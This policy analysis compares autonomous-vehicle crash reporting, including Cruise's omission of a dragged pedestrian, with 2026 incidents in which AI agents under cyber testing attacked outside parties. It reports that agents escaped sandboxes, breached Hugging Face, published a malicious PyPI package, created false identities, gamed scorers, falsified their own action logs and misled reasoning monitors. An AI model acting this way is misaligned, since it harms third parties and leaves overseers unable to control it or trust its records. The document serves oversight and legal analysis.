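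Since 1 July 2026 the DMV has also received information from people outside the companies. A police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. When the officer issues a notice without stopping the car, a copy also goes directly to the DMV. The DMV can also ask a company about an incident after a credible report from another agency or the public, or after something appears online.

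### The federal crash reports

For crashes, California relies on the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in June 2021. The order requires named companies, but not car owners, to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. In May 2026 it covered 106 companies, including carmakers, equipment suppliers and operators of test fleets.

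The order expressly includes prototypes, so a company can't avoid it by saying its car is still in development. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA chose this period to allow for the handover between car and driver. Without this window, a company might avoid reporting a crash because the test driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact.

The current thresholds come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If a crash only damages property, the company must report it by the 15th of the following month when the damage is likely to exceed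 $1,000, or when its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of a crash, even if that notice is an unverified allegation. If important details of a serious crash change, the company must send an update by the 15th of the next month. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

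The June 2025 amendment to the order eliminated reports due within one day, monthly reports from companies with no crashes, and routine updates with nothing new. It also ended most requirements for two companies to report the same crash. NHTSA estimates that reporting time fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

The amendment also dropped the requirement to report many minor collisions in which someone else hits a stationary test car. NHTSA says such reports rarely lead to further action. That may be true of individual reports, but a series of minor collisions, like the rear-end crashes Uber's test cars had before Tempe, can be an early sign that a car behaves in ways other drivers don't expect.

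NHTSA declined to change its reporting order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May. The agency responded to fourteen public comments and sought approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. If the federal government withdraws the order, California requires companies to continue sending the state the same reports under the June 2025 terms.

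NHTSA describes the order as an early warning system, which it uses to choose crashes to investigate. By 2023 it had also used the data to encourage several voluntary recalls, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Companies disputed whether recall rules should apply to prototypes that the manufacturer itself operates. Their doubt is understandable, since recalls exist mainly to reach customers, and a company can change the software on its own test cars overnight. But a recall also puts the defect on the public record. When Pony.ai recalled only three test cars in 2022, after one of them hit a road divider and a sign in Fremont, California, other developers and the public could learn what had gone wrong.

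The federal data are poor for comparing companies because they don't include mileage. Suppose Tamarack reports five crashes in 100,000 miles and Bristlecone reports fifty in five million. Tamarack has fewer crashes, but its crash rate is five times higher. NHTSA refused to add mileage, saying that the order isn't meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that investigators can ask for the mileage when they need it. NHTSA also warns that some charts of the data have counted the same crash more than once.

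California can now do part of this calculation. It receives the federal report of every crash a permit holder's test car has in the state, and it has the company's monthly test mileage. The result is still crude, because the mileage isn't broken down by type of road. But it is much better than miles per disengagement, since crashes depend less than disengagements do on a test driver's caution or a company's definitions.

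The public sees less of a crash report than regulators do. In a letter to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) objected that companies can claim confidentiality for the written account of a crash, often the only part of the report that explains how the crash happened. It argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. NHTSA replied that federal law requires it to protect confidential business information, and that it has limited such claims to three fields of the form. California requires the full report, so the DMV should at least see what a company has withheld from the public.

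Consumer Reports also criticised the rule that a company need report only crashes it has notice of. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called a month after it happened. Its cars were sending back data on how the system performed, but Ford had not set up the data collection to detect crashes. Unnoticed crashes are a smaller problem for test fleets, since the company owns the cars and watches them closely. The greater risk there is that the company knows exactly what happened and leaves it out of its report.

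### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing Market Street in San Francisco against the light when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran into her, then stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so the car set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 mph, before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

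The first collision would have been hard for any driver to avoid. Cruise's system was at fault for moving the car again afterward, because an attentive human who had just hit someone would not have driven on without checking where that person was.

Cruise's public statement said that its car had braked aggressively to reduce the impact, but did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. The next day, Cruise staff held video calls with officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The report Cruise filed under the Standing General Order also left it out.

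The DMV said that at its meeting with Cruise it had seen footage only up to the car's first stop, while Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. It did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators, and it blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Even on this fairly generous account, Cruise chose to leave officials to notice for themselves that its car had dragged an injured woman along the road.

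The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with drivers in the seat. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

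Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to correct the software's response after a collision. Its chief executive resigned that month, and the company dismissed nine other leaders in December. The official penalties took longer:

| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, plus closer supervision |
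| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation; prosecution deferred |

In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business. The fines came to about $2.1 million, so the suspension and the loss of trust hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. A company considering whether to conceal something probably has more to fear from losing its permit than from a fine. But the risk of losing a permit deters concealment only if the company expects the regulator to find out.

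The reporting system worked as planned in most respects. Cruise met regulators within a day, tried to show them a video and filed a federal report. A statistical summary of that report could have accurately recorded that a pedestrian was struck after another car had hit her, but missed the main problem, which was that the Cruise car then dragged her. That detail belonged in the written account, which only Cruise could supply. Two agencies compared what they knew, which is how the DMV discovered that Cruise had omitted the dragging.

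The delay also put other people at risk. For about three weeks after the crash, Cruise's driverless cars kept driving around San Francisco with the same fault. No one else was caught under one. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, the DMV could have decided then whether the cars should stay on the road.

NHTSA has decided not to require independent verification of crash reports. It argues that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, news coverage and complaints. Speed matters because the same fault might soon hurt someone else. But the agency could accept a prompt first report and then check the serious cases against the car's own recordings.

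### Thirty seconds of sensor data

California's rules make such a check possible. Every autonomous test car must have a separate mechanism that stores its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Nobody must be able to overwrite the data, and the company must keep it for three years. The California DMV can ask for camera footage, the car's speed, its distance from objects in its path, and the steering and braking commands the system gave.

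Such data can correct an incomplete or mistaken account, and the Tempe investigators relied on it heavily. A company also has less reason to slant its report if it knows the regulator can obtain the data. But the rule doesn't require the company to send the data unless the DMV asks, and the DMV may not ask if the written report makes the crash look like someone else's fault.

The rule also covers too short a period. In the Cruise case, the required 30 seconds would have ended when the car hit the woman, just before it dragged her. Cruise did have footage of what followed, and the DMV can now request visual evidence of an incident with no such time limit. But the rule doesn't require companies to keep footage of what happens after a collision. A better rule would require the car to keep recording until someone had made the scene safe, and the company to send the recording to the DMV whenever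 a crash injured someone.

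## AI tests that reached real systems in 2026

Between 21 July and 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta each disclosed that models had acted against outsiders during tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. When a model attacks another company's computers during a test, that company and the people running the test may both fail to notice. Outsiders are less likely to learn of such an attack than of a robotaxi crash, which usually leaves a damaged car or an injured person in the street.

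### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws. It sells one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not plan to release the other, a research prototype. The evaluation, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software to attack and specifies the flaw it must use.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off its usual cyber filters and intended the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could download software packages from a shared internal service, but otherwise each had to work alone. A general security tool monitored the research network. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but it had mostly used them on coding agents used by its staff rather than on research tests.

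Early signs of trouble appeared during training runs in May. On 12 May an agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and others had used strangers' accounts to create a repository on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at around this time. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face led to the later attack. But a rule that applied only to evaluations might not have covered these incidents, because they happened during training.

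On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took administrator control of the shared service. A security alert the next day led staff to the evaluation, and they worked out that agents were using the service to exchange notes. But the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept going until the service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating. Agents were on the internet again by the early hours of 8 July.

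Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. They also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used somebody else's account on another service to store files.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert because agents were now attacking its own systems. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, linked the agents to the breach and told Hugging Face. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act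 on several signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research prototype.

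Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted route. They worked together on ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They were trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

During testing at OpenAI, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful falsifications, all of them small tests. For test cars, California requires companies to store crash data where nobody can overwrite it.

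Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their investigation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates under review and could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope left out the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's handling of the attack. The researchers had about 1,300 very long records to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They saw no specific sign that the model had misled them, but could not rule it out. The investigation's counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its account of what the agents were trying to do.

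### Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, in three incidents affecting three organisations.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, the same kind of hunt for hidden data that AISI set its agents. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's cyber skills. The contractor Irregular had built the environment. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The environment was actually online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Anthropic had turned off its usual filters, and neither company was monitoring the runs closely enough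 to notice.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in a fuller assessment in September that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after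 concluding that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents occurred in April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the attacks.

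In August Anthropic found a set of records that its July review had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often a model attacks outsiders when it has the opportunity, because many of the runs may have given the agent no reason to look beyond its sandbox. The rate in AISI's smaller test was far higher.

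### The AI Security Institute

Of the four tests, only AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges deliberately gave the agents open internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. AISI had general security monitoring on its research systems, but nothing designed to monitor the agents during an evaluation.

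AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

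The maintainer refused the code. The agent had also sent files to other people, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance. These people also spent time fending off a government test they did not know about.

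The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account on 4 August, after notifying GitHub. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

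In October, AISI published a follow-up by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original test and questioned it about what the test allowed. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

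### Meta

Much less is known about Meta's case. Irregular was also running cybersecurity evaluations for Meta, and a misconfiguration gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said the model had exploited a vulnerability in "a third-party service" and that it was investigating. The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the breached company's internal systems.

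According to The News (2026), Irregular called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and said it involved no escape from a sandbox. If so, one contractor's mistake exposed outsiders to two developers' models.

Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" on American public radio, in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta did not name the victim. The public accounts don't make clear when the attack happened, how long it lasted, or whether Meta, Irregular or the victim noticed it first. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Meta's case was milder than Anthropic's or whether Meta has disclosed less about it.

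### Why the tests reached outsiders

The dates show where most of the delay occurred:

| Test | Attack on outsiders began | Tester discovered its part | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April (earliest) | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
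| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | By 6 August |

These testers were mostly slower to notice incidents than to disclose them. OpenAI and AISI published within about a week of learning what had happened. Anthropic did the same with its first three incidents, but it had taken three months or more to notice the earliest. Cruise, by contrast, knew within hours that its car had dragged a woman along the street and left this out of its report.

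Several causes were at work, in different combinations:

| Cause | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents got past the containment | Yes | No | No | No, according to Irregular |
| Internet access by mistake | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Internet access on purpose | No | No | Yes | No |
| No effective live monitoring of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Tasks with no permitted solution | Many | Agents could not reach the target in some runs | Faulty prompts implied this in some runs | Unclear |

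The first three causes all put an agent on the open internet, but they call for different remedies. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, but the isolation was too weak for the models it was testing. Anthropic thought its test environment was isolated from the internet when it was not. This was probably the easiest failure to prevent, since someone could have checked before each test whether the machines could reach the internet. AISI knew its agents had access to the open internet but misjudged what they would do there.

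METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly encouraging but not conclusive, because Anthropic's first search missed a case.

Better monitoring would have shortened most of these incidents. The security expert Katie Moussouris told Fortune (2026) that she was surprised by how slowly Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had noticed what their models were doing, and that none of them had been watching in real time. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone checking every few hours could have stopped most of them partway. The malicious package would have been harder to catch in time because it was public for only about an hour, and a monitor would have had to react almost at once to protect the 15 systems that ran it.

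Staff also have to act on what monitoring detects. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the right evaluation, but they let it continue. On 19 July, staff took more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the runs, and in that time the agents extended their access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the June alert came even earlier and did not prevent the attack.

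Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic ran several of its newer monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that blocked dangerous actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that reviewed the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had written so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. Uber's supervisors failed to watch their footage of the test driver in Tempe, whereas a supervisor who did read Mythos 5's reasoning might have been wrongly reassured.

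Unsolvable tasks seem to have mattered a good deal at OpenAI. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) have never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Adjusting for the number of tasks in each group (93/198 against 7/700) suggests that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

This doesn't prove that impossibility itself caused the misconduct. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. Either way, an agent with an impossible task and a large budget has a lot of time to look for something it shouldn't do.

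In some runs at AISI, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the agent could solve the task only by exceeding its scope. AISI found that in other runs the agent exceeded its scope even though its instructions were sufficient to solve the task as intended. Fixing the tasks would therefore have reduced this behavior but not eliminated it.

### Two readings of the models' conduct

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the models in these incidents did what people had built them to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, emphasises that the models repeatedly chose unauthorised routes. A model could do both, but the two readings point to different faults. If Mitchell is right, the developers should look mainly at how they built and tested the models. Hobbhahn's reading suggests that better instructions and tidier test environments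 may not be enough.

Mitchell's interpretation explains a good deal. People had told all of these models to carry out attacks and removed the filters that would normally block such attacks. The agents kept working on their assigned tasks or on ways to cheat at them, and Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that the agents had goals beyond the exercise.

The training records also support Mitchell. OpenAI had trained its prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During training, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. OpenAI found that both this kind of cheating and agents' probing of the systems around them became more common over the training runs behind the incident.

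Models' behaviour also depended heavily on the test conditions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and supporting software used in its commercial products. The test results therefore don't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

But "built to do" can mean what the developer intended or what the training produced. Mitchell's reading fits the second meaning much better. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and in its summary it described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

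Hobbhahn's reading fits the OpenAI case best. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents found a way onto the internet in May and another in July, after OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope but joined it anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some of them may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, which would help explain their conduct without making it authorised.

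The Anthropic cases are less clear, because the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits and wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. In July Anthropic leaned towards Mitchell's side, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. The models had treated real systems as part of a simulation, which Anthropic considered arguably reasonable.

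Anthropic changed its view in September, after experiments that tested the two readings fairly directly. Researchers restarted the models from points partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. If a model had attacked only because it misunderstood its situation, correcting the misunderstanding should have stopped the attack.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its conduct was reckless, since it almost never checked its assumption, but confusion about the rules explains much of it.

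Mythos 5, by contrast, attacked about as readily as before when researchers made it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence one piece at a time, without the run's history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

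The internal research model had seemed the best behaved of the three because it stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But when researchers reran it from earlier points in that run, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The choice of model also seems to have mattered in AISI's tests. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained out-of-scope actions, compared with one of the 79 runs with the other six models. If all the models had been equally prone to such actions, a split at least that lopsided towards Mythos 5 would occur by chance only about one time in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not entirely so, because some agents reused accounts and files left by an earlier one. Some of the other models may also have lacked the skill to get as far. Even so, the gap is hard to explain by the test conditions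 alone.

The facts therefore support Mitchell on where the behaviour came from and Hobbhahn on what the behaviour was, at least for OpenAI's prototype and Mythos 5. Newer models may behave better. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Nobody can safely test how often they would do the same on the real internet.

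## What the law asks of AI tests today

No government required a permit for the tests that reached outsiders in 2026. Most AI laws regulate the release of a model. The few that apply earlier mainly cover how a company assesses its models, and barely cover how it runs a test. In January 2025, eighteen months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR argued that rules focused on release would miss much of the danger.

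### METR's case against waiting for release

METR compares powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology because a developer can put the public at risk merely by possessing such a model or using it internally. Developers of pathogens and nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before deployment. METR also objects to companies keeping a model secret until release, because by then the public has already unknowingly borne some of the risk.

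The risk of theft shows most clearly why the timing of tests matters. A company can end the risks from customers or staff using a model by stopping that use. But someone can steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at any time after training, even if nobody runs the model again. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent a theft months earlier.

METR wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to avoid building one that their precautions can't handle. It also wants them to secure the weights, monitor internal use, and publish their policies for deciding whether to build a larger model. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would help outsiders find out whether a company follows those policies.

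The strength of this argument depends mainly on how dangerous an unreleased model can be. About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident were copies of a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a sceptic can no longer reply, as one fairly could have in January 2025, that METR was describing future models. But the incidents don't confirm everything on METR's list. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody stole a model's weights, and no employee turned a model against the public.

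A more practical objection is that the stages before release are harder to identify than release itself. A developer may save many versions of a model over months of training, so someone has to decide which ones need a test. A law could use the start of "widespread internal usage", which is METR's minimum, but a company could dispute when its usage became widespread. Disclosure also creates a security risk, because thieves can learn from it that a powerful unreleased model is worth stealing. METR concedes this, so it asks companies to disclose their policies and any dangerous capabilities rather than everything about their models.

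Lawmakers also worry about regulating too early. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, acting too soon could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. California responded by letting companies design their own precautions but requiring them to disclose evidence about the risks.

### What SB 53 requires before release

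California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain how the company reviews that risk before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model used internally will bypass the people and systems overseeing it. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and tells OES in writing.

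SB 53 therefore gives METR part of what it wanted. Its weakness is that the company largely decides what to assess. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, warn that if a company must report only what it assesses and the law sets no minimum for assessment, the company has a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The public can't check what was assessed, because the summaries are confidential. A California Legislature analysis lists confidentiality among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

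A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore give an unreleased model to an outside tester without first publishing a report. This exclusion is sensible because requiring a report might discourage companies from using outside testers. But it also means people uninvolved in a test can be exposed to it with no way of knowing the model exists.

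The part of SB 53 closest to a crash-reporting rule is its duty to report a "critical safety incident". A developer has 15 days from discovering one to tell the OES. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

| Kind of incident | What else must be true |
|---|---|
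| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury results |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | The behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and falls outside an evaluation designed to elicit it |

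Late in the process, the legislature narrowed some of these categories to cover only incidents that cause harm, so they give little early warning. A developer that lost control of a model for a week would have nothing to report under the third category if nobody was hurt.

The 10²⁶ threshold also leaves out smaller models, so developers may report incidents involving them but don't have to. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes this kind of gap as urgent. It cites a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next.

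### Whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents did not physically injure anyone, and there is no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. That rules out the first three categories, so only the fourth could apply.

In July the press reported that California's SB 53 didn't apply because the agents were in a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Mission Local described the reporting duty as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

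The statute's exclusion appears only in the fourth category and applies to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. If OpenAI had set up a test to see whether a model would tamper with its own logs, and the model had done so, OpenAI would not have had to report it. METR reads the exclusion the same way in its guide to frontier AI rules. But OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit specified software flaws. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, and this seems right. If an agent in any kind of test caused someone's death by escaping its developer's control, the developer would have to report it under the third category.

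The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, described the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omitted the fourth category, the only one that could have applied.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's agents met the rest of the fourth category. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that they had, with successful falsifications in about 7% of the records. These were all small tests, but they are at least evidence of deceptive techniques aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

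The last requirement is an increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than a disaster that kills 50 people. But there is a reasonable argument that the incident satisfied it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and about 700 agents together did roughly that. The effects were small, but the law requires only evidence of greater risk in this category.

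The state disagreed in August, when Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the OES, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Wijk and colleagues had not yet published their findings on falsified records. An OES spokesperson later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain which requirement the attack failed to meet.

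The fourth category fits AISI's incident even less well because it covers deception "against the frontier developer". The agent in AISI's test created false identities to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project, and Anthropic, the model's developer, wasn't running the test. So a model could deceive both a member of the public and the government body testing it without meeting this part of the definition.

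Even if OpenAI had been required to report, the deadline might have been too late to help Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started on 27 June, when an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were exchanging notes, they would have ended on 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began.

The report could also have been very short. SB 53 requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A company could comply without answering any of Arnold and Llerena's questions about how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* states that the OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

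### Proposed changes in California, and New York's version

OpenAI opposed California's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

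OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would also cover training runs, which is useful because OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training in May. But the wording joins two conditions with "and", so behaviour may have to meet both. When the agent in AISI's test pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, it was trying to get past a person, and it may not have put any confidential information at risk. A law that used this wording might therefore not require monitoring for such behaviour.

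The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September 2026, called for advice on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It also called for advice on placing independent auditors inside AI companies and requiring a way to shut down frontier models.

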